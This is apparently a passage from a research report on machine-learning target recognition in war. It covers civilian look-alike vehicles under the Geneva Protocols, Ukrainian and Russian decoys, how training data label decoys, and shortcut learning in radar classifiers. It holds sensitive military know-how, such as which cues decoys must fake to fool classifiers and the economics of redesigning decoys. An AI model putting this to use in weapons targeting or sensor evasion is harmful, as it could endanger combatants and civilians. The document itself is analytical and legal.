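Ambulances can cause the opposite mistake. An army may use an armoured carrier as an ambulance, and a classifier that correctly recognises the carrier will report a protected vehicle as a target. A painted red cross may be visible to an ordinary camera but not to a radar. *A next generation protective emblem*, by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, therefore proposes protective markings that work across different sensor frequencies. These markings would help only if armies trained their software to recognise them and the other side didn't misuse them.

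It is safer for the classifier to report "pickup" or "armoured carrier" and for people with other information to judge the vehicle's legal status. They might know where the vehicle came from, who loaded it or whether it has stopped at a hospital. Hard-negative training can then improve the part of the task that can be done from an image.

### What the law asks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone planning or deciding on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. In cases of doubt, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes isn't making an effective contribution to military action. An ordinary lorry or pickup seems to fall under that presumption.

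Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target doesn't require certainty or the most advanced equipment, but attackers must use the most effective means reasonably available and get more information when they are in doubt. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects. Algeria, in a declaration published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, interprets "everything feasible" in light of the circumstances, information and means available at the time.

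The protocol sets no minimum percentage that an alert must reach. If only 16 percent of a system's alerts are correct, an alert by itself is hardly more than a suspicion, even if the software displays "tank, 99 percent" beside it. At 66 percent, one alert in three still points to a civilian vehicle. In either case, the alert is a reason to look again, for example with another sensor or by watching the vehicle for longer. The duty to use the best means reasonably available also gives an army a reason to use a better-trained classifier if it has one.

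The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that decision to a machine. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, so the commander has to judge in advance every strike it might make. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reaffirmed that humanitarian law applies to such weapons. The ICRC has warned, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, that target recognition software based on machine learning could make autonomous weapons less predictable.

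### Less harm or false confidence?

The case for training on civilian look-alikes is strongest in what the 2026 follow-up calls "kill zones", areas that drones patrol continuously and where operators may treat any moving vehicle as a target. A classifier that rejected even 99 percent of civilian vehicles could save many lives there if operators heeded it. Maksimovic and colleagues argue that better classification could reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC accepts in *New Technologies of Warfare* that technology can make weapons more precise and military decisions better informed.

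Training on civilian look-alikes may not protect civilian vehicles if it leads people to trust the software too much. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 civilian vehicles and a reviewer catches 95 of the errors, leaving five vehicles at risk. Hard-negative training cuts the errors to ten, but these are the vehicles that look most military, and the reviewer has got used to the software being right. If the reviewer catches only half of them, five vehicles are still at risk. Detecting this would take a trial of the whole system, including the reviewer, not just a test of the classifier.

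An army may also use a better classifier in more places. If the false acceptance rate falls tenfold but the army searches roads with ten times as many civilian vehicles, the number of false alerts stays the same. The ICRC sees a trend towards looser limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they attack. It wants binding rules that would limit the types of target and keep these weapons out of places with civilians. Under such rules, training on civilian look-alikes would be a backup for the occasional car that enters the area by mistake.

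## What does the war in Ukraine show about telling decoys from real equipment?

Decoys in Ukraine have fooled some experienced human observers, and the people who spot them rely partly on cues that a single picture doesn't contain. There is much less evidence about classifiers. Both sides use software to pick out vehicles in drone video, but neither army seems to have published how often its software mistakes a decoy for a real vehicle.

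### Plywood guns and inflatable launchers

The best-documented Ukrainian decoys are copies of the M777, a towed howitzer. For *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, a BBC Monitoring report, Shevchenko interviewed two volunteer groups that make them. Na Chasi has supplied about 160, and two people can put one together in three minutes without tools. Reaktyvna Poshta makes flat-packed plywood ones for $500 to $600 each. Russia often attacks these with the Lancet, an exploding drone that costs about $35,000, roughly 60 times as much as the decoy.

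Ukraine's allies have supplied more than 150 real M777 howitzers, and Na Chasi alone has made about as many copies. Shevchenko reports, without giving a source, that for some types of weapon, at least half of those in Ukraine are fakes.

If that is right, even a mediocre decoy class would be useful. Suppose a drone encounters equal numbers of real and fake howitzers, and its classifier accepts 90 percent of each. Half of its alerts are then real. If training on decoys cuts the share of fakes accepted to 30 percent, three quarters of the alerts are real. Civilian vehicles are a harder problem in this respect because they heavily outnumber targets.

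Russia has a similar range of decoys. The firm Rusbal makes flat ones meant to fool observers in the air or in space, reflectors that deceive radar, and devices that imitate engine heat or soldiers' radio traffic. Volunteers in Novosibirsk have made uniformed dummies with heating wire under their jackets.

In November 2026 the British newspaper The Telegraph reported that inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were for sale on Chinese and Russian websites. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), a Ukrainian account of that report. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, and inflatable hangars with a heat signature that suggests something is inside. Militarnyi mentions no independent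 test of these claims. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes Chinese decoys as not very convincing, but the only expert it interviewed, Viktor Talanov, designs inflatable decoys.

It is also unclear how many decoys Russia has bought. The Telegraph found that since the full-scale invasion Russia had imported at least 10 billion rubles' worth of Chinese goods under a customs code that decoy makers use. Militarnyi notes that the code also covers sports and tourism equipment, including civilian inflatables. Three days later Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, wrote in the German newspaper taz that Russia had imported about 110 million euros' worth of inflatable fighter jets, tanks and other equipment, mostly from China. This is probably about the same total, with all the civilian goods counted as decoys. The Telegraph does say that earlier reports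 had confirmed that Russia uses some Chinese decoys, so the trade is real.

### Mannequins and a dummy launcher

Some newer decoys may be meant to fool software. In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine, posed as teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports this view but cites no Russian statement and no example of a drone attacking a mannequin.

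A simpler explanation is that Ukrainian drone units had been striking the real teams since at least May, which gave Russia reason to put out fakes even if a person was choosing every target. A mannequin that fools a classifier will often also fool a tired operator watching compressed video.

In December 2026 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy of the Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* that Russian troops leave such dummies in plain view near real weapons that are much better hidden. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the gun and may find the dummy first. A classifier that rejected the dummy could keep the crew from ending the search too early, though it wouldn't find the hidden weapon.

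Falin also described a wrecked Russian tank that troops had camouflaged to look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better shelter nearby. A classifier that labelled the wreck "tank" would be correct, but the strike would still go to the wrong place. Training on inflatable and plywood decoys wouldn't help, because the wreck has the same steel and shape as the target. It no longer works, but that may not be visible from above.

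### How people tell them apart

The fullest account of operators' methods is *Без права на ошибку* (2026), in which the Russian state newspaper Российская газета reports on a visit to a drone unit on the Dnipro. The unit's operators face heat traps, false radio transmitters and dummies made of plywood and canvas. According to the article, footpaths form around a real position however well its crew hides it. A combination of small signs also reveals it, such as the heat from a generator, the glare of a tablet screen at night or a drone taking off. The unit attacks when these signs all point to the same place.

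Ukrainian crews know about such cues and reproduce some of them. Shevchenko reports that a convincing site has wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. One visiting Ukrainian commander mistook the decoys at such a site for real M777s and asked who had ordered them there. Crews also fire a real mortar, quickly remove it and leave a decoy in its place. The shot, footprints and disturbed ground that an observer sees are then real evidence of a mortar that is no longer there.

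The table lists what each kind of cue requires. The entries on changing heat and a second angle are inferred from how the decoys work, not drawn from methods that a unit has described.

| Cue | What the observer needs | How decoy crews respond |
|---|---|---|
| Paths, ruts and crates | One picture with enough of the surrounding ground | They add them to the site |
| Engine or generator heat | A thermal camera, and time to see the heat change | They fit a heat source |
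| People at work, drones taking off | Continuous video | They put out dummies |
| Movement | Several visits | They move the decoy between visits |
| Shape from another side | A second viewpoint | They use full-size copies instead of flat ones |
| Radio traffic | A radio receiver | They add a transmitter |

A classifier that works on single pictures can fully use only the first cue, and it loses most of that cue if the software crops the picture closely around the vehicle. With a thermal camera, it can also detect that an object is warm, but not that the engine has been cooling since the vehicle parked. A drone diving at its target takes many pictures, but nearly all show the same side of the target.

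This is a limit of the single-image design. A reconnaissance drone that circles for ten minutes collects several of these cues, and software that combined them could do better. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study written before June 2025 by the US think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine's forces are moving towards software that merges drone pictures, satellite photographs, sound and text. The study doesn't describe using that software to separate decoys from real equipment.

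Watching for longer also gives a real launcher time to leave before the observer is sure it is real. Talanov argues in Forces News that a decoy can be useful even after the enemy recognises it, since moving it creates new doubt. A list of known decoy positions therefore goes out of date quickly.

The reliability of the human operators is unknown. An article in Российская газета opens with an operator who knows that only two of the targets on his screen are real, but it gives no count of decoys the unit attacked by mistake or real vehicles it passed over. The article is also a flattering profile of a commander who had just received a medal.

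### What does a strike on a decoy prove?

In June 2023, pro-war Russian social media accounts spread a video of a drone apparently destroying a Ukrainian tank in a massive explosion. Ukrainian footage then showed a laughing soldier pointing at the burning wreckage and saying the Russians had hit his wooden tank. Talanov similarly says that an M270 rocket launcher in a Russian strike video was one of his inflatables.

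These cases are useful because both sides' accounts are available. A strike video alone shows only what the attacker believed the target was, or wanted others to believe it was. The first video also shows why a dramatic explosion doesn't confirm that the target was real.

Hitting a decoy doesn't prove that the operator was fooled, either. The Russian unit on the Dnipro gives new operators known decoys as practice targets, usually with captured drones whose batteries are about to run out. An operator may also attack something that is probably fake because the possible gain is large. If destroying a real howitzer is worth $1 million to Russia, a $35,000 Lancet is worth using whenever the chance that the howitzer is real exceeds 3.5 percent.

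The videos also leave out the decoys that failed, because nobody publishes footage of a drone flying past one. If drones fly over 1,000 decoys and their operators correctly ignore 950, the other 50 still supply 50 videos of successful deception. The same applies to the Ukrainian decoy nicknamed Tolya. Its maker says it has survived at least 14 Lancets, worth $490,000 at $35,000 each, in more than a year at the front. A maker will naturally talk about his most successful decoy, and the average one may attract far fewer Lancets.

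Official claims are also unreliable. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* cites Russian claims to have destroyed more HIMARS rocket launchers than Ukraine had received. Some of those claims must be false. Strikes on decoys could explain part of the excess, but so could counting the same launcher twice or inventing successes.

Measuring how often decoys work requires knowing which objects were fake and what the other side thought they were. The defender knows the first and the attacker knows the second, but both have reasons to exaggerate in what they release.

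### How much of the recognition is automatic?

In most of the well-known strikes on decoys, a person chose the target, so these strikes are evidence about how well people recognise decoys. Many drones with "machine vision" only take over steering at the end of the attack. The operator selects an object, the software stores its image, and the drone follows that image even if it loses its radio link. The software doesn't have to identify the object, so it will follow a plywood howitzer just as it would a real one.

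A Lancet can also lose its target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from ISW, a US institute that tracks the war, describes footage from January 2024 in which one locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This was a tracking failure, so it isn't evidence of how a classifier would have handled a decoy.

ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

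By 2026 automatic recognition played a larger part in targeting. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026, at a reported price of $6,000. Its software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone then attacks by itself. Some experts think it could also find and strike targets with no human involved, but Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. ISW reported Russian tests in May 2025 of small groups of drones that reportedly choose their own targets and need no approval for the final strike.

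The person who approves a Hornet strike could catch a decoy that the software missed, but only if the picture is good enough. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 in ideal conditions. But a Ukrainian drone maker quoted by ISW said that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

Even the longer range may be too far to see what makes a decoy different. Suppose a camera is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. At 1 kilometre each pixel covers about 60 centimetres, so a 7-metre hull is only 12 pixels long. That may be enough to recognise the outline of a tank, but a seam or a fold in the fabric is far too small to appear. At 100 metres the hull is about 116 pixels long, but by then the drone has nearly arrived. A classifier trained on close-up pictures of decoys could therefore do well in a test but lack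 the details it relies on when it has to choose a target.

UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukrainian software can detect Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. This figure measures speed, but a system could mistake an inflatable decoy for real hardware just as quickly.

### Do the training data label decoys?

Developers on both sides now have a lot of combat footage. In January 2026, Ukraine set up the Dataroom, a secure system in which companies can train and test their software on military data (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that more than 100 companies were using it by June and gave its purpose as detecting Shahed-type attack drones (*Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*).

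In August Ukraine's defence ministry opened a second platform, Avengers Labs, to Ukrainian companies. The news site Texty reports in *Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою* that the platform holds 5 million battlefield images. A later agreement opened it to British companies, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Up to 12 British firms can train on the images but can't take them out of the system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Russia's defence ministry also has a service that gives drone developers combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

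There are thousands of decoys at the front, so some of these images almost certainly show them. How the decoys are labelled matters for training, but a limited search found no statement about this from a ministry, a unit or a developer. There is also good reason to keep a decoy class secret, because an enemy who knew of it would start designing decoys to get past it.

The most specific public description of a system's classes is for ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that adds target recognition to strike drones. CSIS says it can identify objects including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The list includes civilian vehicles but no decoys. The developers trained ZIR on open-source data, so it could have learned to classify plywood tanks as real ones from social media pictures wrongly captioned "destroyed tank".

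Ministry footage could contain the same mistake. Suppose a collection has 400 pictures of one design of plywood howitzer. In 300 of them, the drone crew believed the gun was real, so those pictures are labeled "howitzer". The other 100 are labeled "decoy". A classifier that fits these labels as well as possible will give the next picture of that decoy a 75 percent probability of being a howitzer. Someone has to confirm what each object was, for instance from later footage of the wreckage, before the pictures can serve as known negatives.

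Developers have also said little about how often they retrain. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets because they can update them quickly. The one concrete figure CSIS gives is for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training, and then updates all the stations remotely. Collecting enough pictures may take longer. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need thousands of new images to cope with Russia's striped trucks. Brave1 said that it was continuously adapting to new camouflage but wouldn't discuss specifics.

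The CSIS study is the most optimistic source on whether AI target recognition works against decoys, but it is not entirely consistent. It lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition because they confuse both algorithms and human operators, yet it also states that AI counters decoys by picking up distinctions that people miss. The second claim is best read as a hope for the technology, because the study supports it with no error rate, named system or comparison with human operators. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies that sell the software, and it notes that the systems in use were still limited to basic recognition and tracking.

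### A decoy maker's hypothesis

Maurin (2026) makes the clearest public argument about decoys and classifiers in this war in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Maurin argues that armies should now try to deceive the enemy's whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, as well as the enemy commander. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and has a commercial interest in the argument, having later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoy software that imitates the signatures of military units.

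Maurin's own example doesn't involve a classifier. In January 2025 his side didn't know who held a trench, so he made a radio call pretending to be inside it and asking for help. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers come out of a bunker with an unarmed person, probably a prisoner, and start searching the trench, which revealed who was there. Maurin says that he saw people react, and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

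Maurin expects that a new decoy may get through at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will then recognise it. He treats both predictions as hypotheses. They fit the laboratory results, in which a new decoy corresponds to a held-out type and a familiar one to a known negative. If classifiers do learn to recognise known decoys, customers will have to keep buying new ones, so the second prediction does not clearly go against his business interests.

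He adds that even a decoy that fails takes up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. This is plausible for analysts, who have little time and are sent the doubtful objects. It is less convincing for the classifier, because one that already processes every vehicle-sized object in a video needs very little extra computing to reject one more.

Maurin's hypothesis would be cheap to test away from the front. Either army could put a captured enemy howitzer, a plywood copy and an inflatable copy on the same ground, film them with its own drones from the distances at which its software normally chooses targets, and count how often the software accepts each one as a target. It could then retrain the software on the plywood copy and check whether it also rejects the inflatable more often. At $500 to $600, the plywood copy would cost at most a tenth of the reported price of one Hornet.

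## Which cues do models learn, and what happens when decoys are redesigned?

A network trained on pictures of real tanks and decoys can use any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to the objects. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use.

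A simple example is a network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position instead of appearance. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in the data favored the intended one.

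Another of their examples, a pneumonia classifier, is closer to the decoy problem. It worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. A classifier that rejects decoys by recognising the field where they stood makes the same mistake.

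### Why decoy pictures invite shortcuts

In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) imagine a network trained on a hundred pictures of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow. This network is likely to call any vehicle on gravel a tank. A decoy collection can easily have the same fault, because developers may have only a few designs, filmed on a few days.

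A rough calculation shows how many accidental differences to expect. Suppose a scene has 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as wet ground or a low sun, and each is equally likely to be present or absent on any filming day. If developers film decoys on d days and real tanks on r other days, the chance that a given feature separates the two sets perfectly is

2 × (1/2)^(d + r)

If decoys and tanks are each filmed on two days, a feature has a 1 in 8 chance of separating them by accident, so about 12 of the 100 features would. With five days each, the chance is 1 in 512, and probably none would. Real features are neither independent nor evenly split, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the formula doesn't include the number of pictures, so 10,000 more frames from the same four days wouldn't help. Geirhos and colleagues similarly warn that even very large datasets contain shortcuts.

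Filming on more days doesn't remove cues on the decoys themselves, such as a seam that they all share.

### How much do radar classifiers rely on the background?

Most of the evidence comes from MSTAR. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier work had ignored similarities between the ground in the training and test images. According to Peng and colleagues, Zhou's team trained a network on the ground alone, without the vehicle or its shadow, and it classified vehicles correctly more than 40 percent of the time.

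That result, like Shaya's with blanked-out vehicles, shows that the background contains information about the class. It doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses it. To find out, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images:

| Visible part of the image | Vehicles named correctly |
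|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Ground and shadow | 27% |
| Ground only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the ground reduced recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely by vehicle type. The network recognised 70 percent of BTR-70 troop carriers from the ground alone but only 6 percent from the vehicle alone. It recognised the ZSU anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone in 99 percent of images.

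The network correctly identified 97 percent of ZIL trucks from the ground alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect it may default to "ZIL" when its confidence is low. Some radar waves also bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so part of the "ground" echo may carry information about the vehicle.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the contribution of each region with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It averages how much a region adds over every order in which the regions could appear. If v is the network's score with only the listed regions visible, the ground's contribution is

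1/3 × [v(ground) − v(nothing)]
+ 1/6 × [v(ground, vehicle) − v(vehicle)]
+ 1/6 × [v(ground, shadow) − v(shadow)]
+ 1/3 × [v(everything) − v(vehicle, shadow)]

The formula also works on Belloni and colleagues' accuracies, if one assumes 10 percent accuracy with everything hidden. The ground then accounts for 33 of the 88 percentage points above chance (38 percent), the vehicle for about 41 (47 percent) and the shadow for about 14 (15 percent). Li and colleagues used the network's raw score for the correct class instead of accuracy, and replaced hidden regions with faint noise. For a small radar network, they got similar shares of 36 percent for the ground, 45 percent for the vehicle and 20 percent for the shadow.

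The ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent across the eight networks and was larger than the vehicle's in four of them. The network with the best test accuracy, 98.2 percent, relied most on the ground, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the network with the worst shortcut.

One cause is the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground. In MSTAR this ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar in each type's training and test images, so a network can use it to identify the vehicle. When Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the ground's brightness so that all types had similar ratios, the networks relied on the ground less. The larger networks still used it, apparently through its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

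### Finding a shortcut and repairing it

Blacking out part of an image is a crude test, because the network has never seen a black patch in training and may fail for that reason alone. Peng and colleagues compared it with a fairer test, in which they cut vehicles and their shadows out of MSTAR images and put them on real ground recorded elsewhere by the same radar. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points in six networks. With blank ground, it fell further for every network, by 56 to 86 points. Even brightening the original ground by about 40 percent lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points.

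The equivalent test for decoys is to film the decoy where the tanks stood and a tank where the decoys stood. If the classifier's predictions match the location instead of the object, it has learned to recognize the location.

Attribution maps show which parts of an image influence a network's answer. Belloni and colleagues made theirs by sliding a small black square across all the test images of a vehicle type and recording how often the network was still right. On most tanks and armoured carriers, accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret area. On the bulldozer, the cab and blade mattered. For the BTR-70 and BRDM carriers, covering the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering its surroundings, which showed that the network was relying on the background.

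These maps hide only one small area at a time, so they can miss a cue when several others are good enough to replace it. A map that highlights a decoy's turret also doesn't show whether the network used the turret's shape or its fabric, but swapping the fabric would.

Background shortcuts turn out to be fairly easy to repair. Peng and colleagues gave the network each training image twice, once as recorded and once with the ground replaced by noise or left blank. Their loss was

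average classification loss on the two versions + λ × difference between their features

The second term penalises the network for producing different features when only the ground has changed. After this training, the networks lost at most 5 points of accuracy on unfamiliar real ground, and their accuracy on the original images was at most 1.3 points lower than before. Most of the gain seems to come from varying the ground, since the second term added only a little over 4 points on real ground. When the ground was brighter than usual, however, three of the six networks still lost 18 to 22 points.

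*Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) separates vehicle features from background features inside the network and reports a 2 percent improvement in accuracy over other advanced methods.

Filming real vehicles and decoys in the same places has a similar effect for a decoy class, especially if each pair is also filmed on the same day and along the same flight path. Varying the sites alone is less reliable, because the decoys may still stand at different sites from the tanks. Belloni and colleagues' second dataset, of scale-model vehicles, used different laboratory backgrounds for training and testing. A network reached 92 percent accuracy on it when trained with shifted and noisy copies of the images, and 79 percent without them.

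Training a classifier to ignore the ground can also make it ignore wheel ruts and footpaths, which human operators use to recognise real positions. Swapping backgrounds at random teaches the network to ignore both the colour of the grass and the ruts. It is better to vary the grass and keep the ruts with the vehicle that made them, but this requires real paired scenes, not cut-outs.

Adding a second sensor also helps, because a decoy must then pass both, and a seam that is invisible to radar may be obvious to a camera. If each sensor wrongly accepted 20 percent of decoys and their errors were independent, only 4 percent would pass both. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a maker who carefully imitates one signature will often do the same for the other. Heat-seeking missiles have combined measurements in practice, but none of these radar studies tested the approach on ground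 decoys.

### Which cues are hard to fake?

A classifier that ignores the background must still rely on features of the object. The table ranks the main cues from cheapest to most expensive to fake. The order is a judgement based on how each cue arises, not a measured result.

| Cue | What it takes to fake or remove |
|---|---|
| Background and placement | Putting the decoy somewhere else |
| Surface texture and seams | A different covering, with the same decoy underneath |
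| Heat pattern | Warmth is cheap, but heat that spreads and fades like an engine's is harder |
| Radar scattering | A bright echo is easy, but one that changes with angle like a real vehicle's is not |
| Weight and ground marks | Making new marks every time the decoy moves |
| Movement and behaviour over time | Something close to a working vehicle and crew |

How reliable some cues are depends on how long the sensor watches. Crews in Ukraine already add ruts to decoy sites, so ground marks are fairly easy to fake in a single picture. They are much better evidence if the observer sees a heavy vehicle make them.

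Ordinary training ignores this ranking. The loss rewards any cue that separates the training images, so a seam works as well as an engine. Networks may even favour cues such as texture, which a decoy maker can change without rebuilding the decoy. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant" because they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape.

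Requiring positive evidence of a real vehicle, as EGUR-A does, also makes the decoy maker's job harder, because adding a realistic pattern of engine heat is usually more difficult than removing a seam. However, the classifier may then reject a real tank whose engine is cold.

### Flares and heat-seeking missiles

Decoy makers and sensor designers competed in the same way earlier, over heat-seeking missiles. The missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, follows infrared radiation from the aircraft, and the aircraft ejects flares to draw it away. Engineers wrote the early rules for rejecting flares by hand instead of using machine learning, but they faced the same problem of fitting a rule to known decoys.

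*Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy training text, explains that the first seekers could not reject flares. A flare only had to be brighter than the aircraft, become bright before it left the seeker's view, and burn until the aircraft was out of view. Designers then began to use the differences between flares and aircraft that these requirements created.

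Colour was an especially useful cue. A flare has to fit in a small tube, and a small object can outshine an engine only by being much hotter. Hotter objects give off a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths. By Planck's law, which relates radiation to temperature, an ideal source at 2,000°C is about five times as bright at 2.5 micrometres as at 4.5, while one at 630°C is about equally bright at both. In clear air, distance dims both bands by nearly the same proportion, so their ratio barely changes. Oh, Doo and colleagues (2000), in *New counter-countermeasure algorithm for two-color infrared seekers*, report that most flare-rejection methods compared bands in some way.

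Open accounts don't date every step of the contest, and some seekers used several cues together. The main moves were:

| Cue used against flares | Change to the flares | Drawback of the change |
|---|---|---|
| They brighten unnaturally fast | Slower brightening | The flare may leave the seeker's view too early |
| They are too hot, so their colour is wrong | Cooler sources with a closer colour match | Less brightness, which also varies with speed and altitude |
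| They slow down sharply after release | Fins or a small thruster | A more complicated device |
| They have the wrong shape or position | Larger sources and several decoys at once | More space and weight |

The motion cue appears in *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles*, and Proietti, writing for the reference site EMSOPEDIA, describes the flares with fins and thrusters. White considers fast brightening too weak a cue to use alone, but says a missile can use it to trigger other checks.

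The drawbacks add up because old seekers remain in service. A slow, cool flare may fool a modern missile but fail against an older one that follows the brightest source. White notes that no fielded system could identify which missile was approaching, so aircraft had to release a mixture of decoys and carry more of them. A new cue can therefore remain a burden even after the other side has learned to counter it.

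In one test, a rejection rule failed on decoys that nobody had redesigned to beat it. From 1985 to 1987, Jack Manclark oversaw Constant Peg, a secret programme in which American pilots trained against Soviet-built fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg*. His team received a flare dispenser from a Soviet aircraft shot down in Afghanistan and got it working on a MiG-21. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012) quotes him as saying that the AIM-9P missile ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but was drawn to Soviet flares.

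The designers had fitted the missile to American flares. The Soviet flares were dirty and inconsistent, and they differed in burn time, brightness and how they separated from the aircraft. In classifier terms, the American flares were known negatives and the Soviet flares were a held-out type. This account is one man's recollection about 25 years later, without a count of trials, but it is a rare example from real military hardware. It suggests that a cruder decoy can defeat a rule designed for a better one.

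### When does a cue last?

White's summary of the contest is that every missile can eventually be countered and every countermeasure eventually defeated, so what matters is time and cost. For a ground decoy, the maker gains from a redesign when

(q₂ − q₁) × B > C₂ − C₁

where q is the chance that the decoy draws an attack, B is the value of each attack it draws, C is its cost, and 1 and 2 mark the old and new designs.

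Suppose each $600 plywood howitzer decoy meets one $35,000 Lancet drone, and training on decoys has cut the chance of an attack to 5 percent. If the wasted Lancet is the only benefit counted, each decoy still wastes $1,750 worth of drones on average, almost three times its price. A redesign that raised the chance to 80 percent would justify spending up to $26,250 more per decoy. Decoy makers therefore have a strong incentive to remove any seam or paint pattern that classifiers rely on, so such cues won't stay useful for long.

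A cue is safest when faking it costs about as much as the real weapon, because the army might then prefer to buy another howitzer, which can also fire. Driving across a field, firing and leaving comes close to this standard. A cue that costs less to fake can also last, as long as faking it costs more than the army would gain from the decoy.

### The retraining race

If the cue stops working, the developers have to retrain the classifier. Suppose they need D days to notice a new decoy, collect and label pictures of it, retrain the classifier and deploy it. If the enemy introduces a new design every A days, the newest design goes unrecognised for a fraction D/A of the time, or all of the time if D is larger than A. If D is 30 days, the newest design goes unrecognised a third of the time when designs change every 90 days, and all of the time when they change every 30 days.

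Labelling may be the slowest step in updating a classifier. Suppose drones film a new decoy ten times a day and each sighting gives 20 usable frames. After ten days, developers would have 2,000 frames, but from only 100 sightings. If later footage confirms what the object was for one sighting in five, collecting 2,000 confirmed frames would take 50 days. Giving the decoy a new covering could take much less time.

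Todd Humphreys describes a similar cycle for Russia's striped trucks in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). He expects each paint scheme to work only until developers retrain the classifier, after which the army can change the paint. Repainting a decoy would start the same cycle.

Decoy makers also have trouble learning whether their designs work. If nobody attacks a decoy, it may have failed, or no drone may have seen it. If it did fail, the maker usually can't tell which cue gave it away. Thousands of old decoys also stay in use after a new design appears, and the classifier can keep rejecting those.

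Decoy makers do much better when they have access to the other side's equipment. *Protecting Army aircraft from missiles involves constant battle to counter adversaries* (Lopez, 2021) describes a US Army laboratory that tests simulated flares against digital models of missiles or actual missile hardware, which reduces the need for slow and expensive flights. An enemy who captured a drone with its classifier intact could likewise test decoys on it and learn much faster than by waiting for attacks, so developers should plan for that case.

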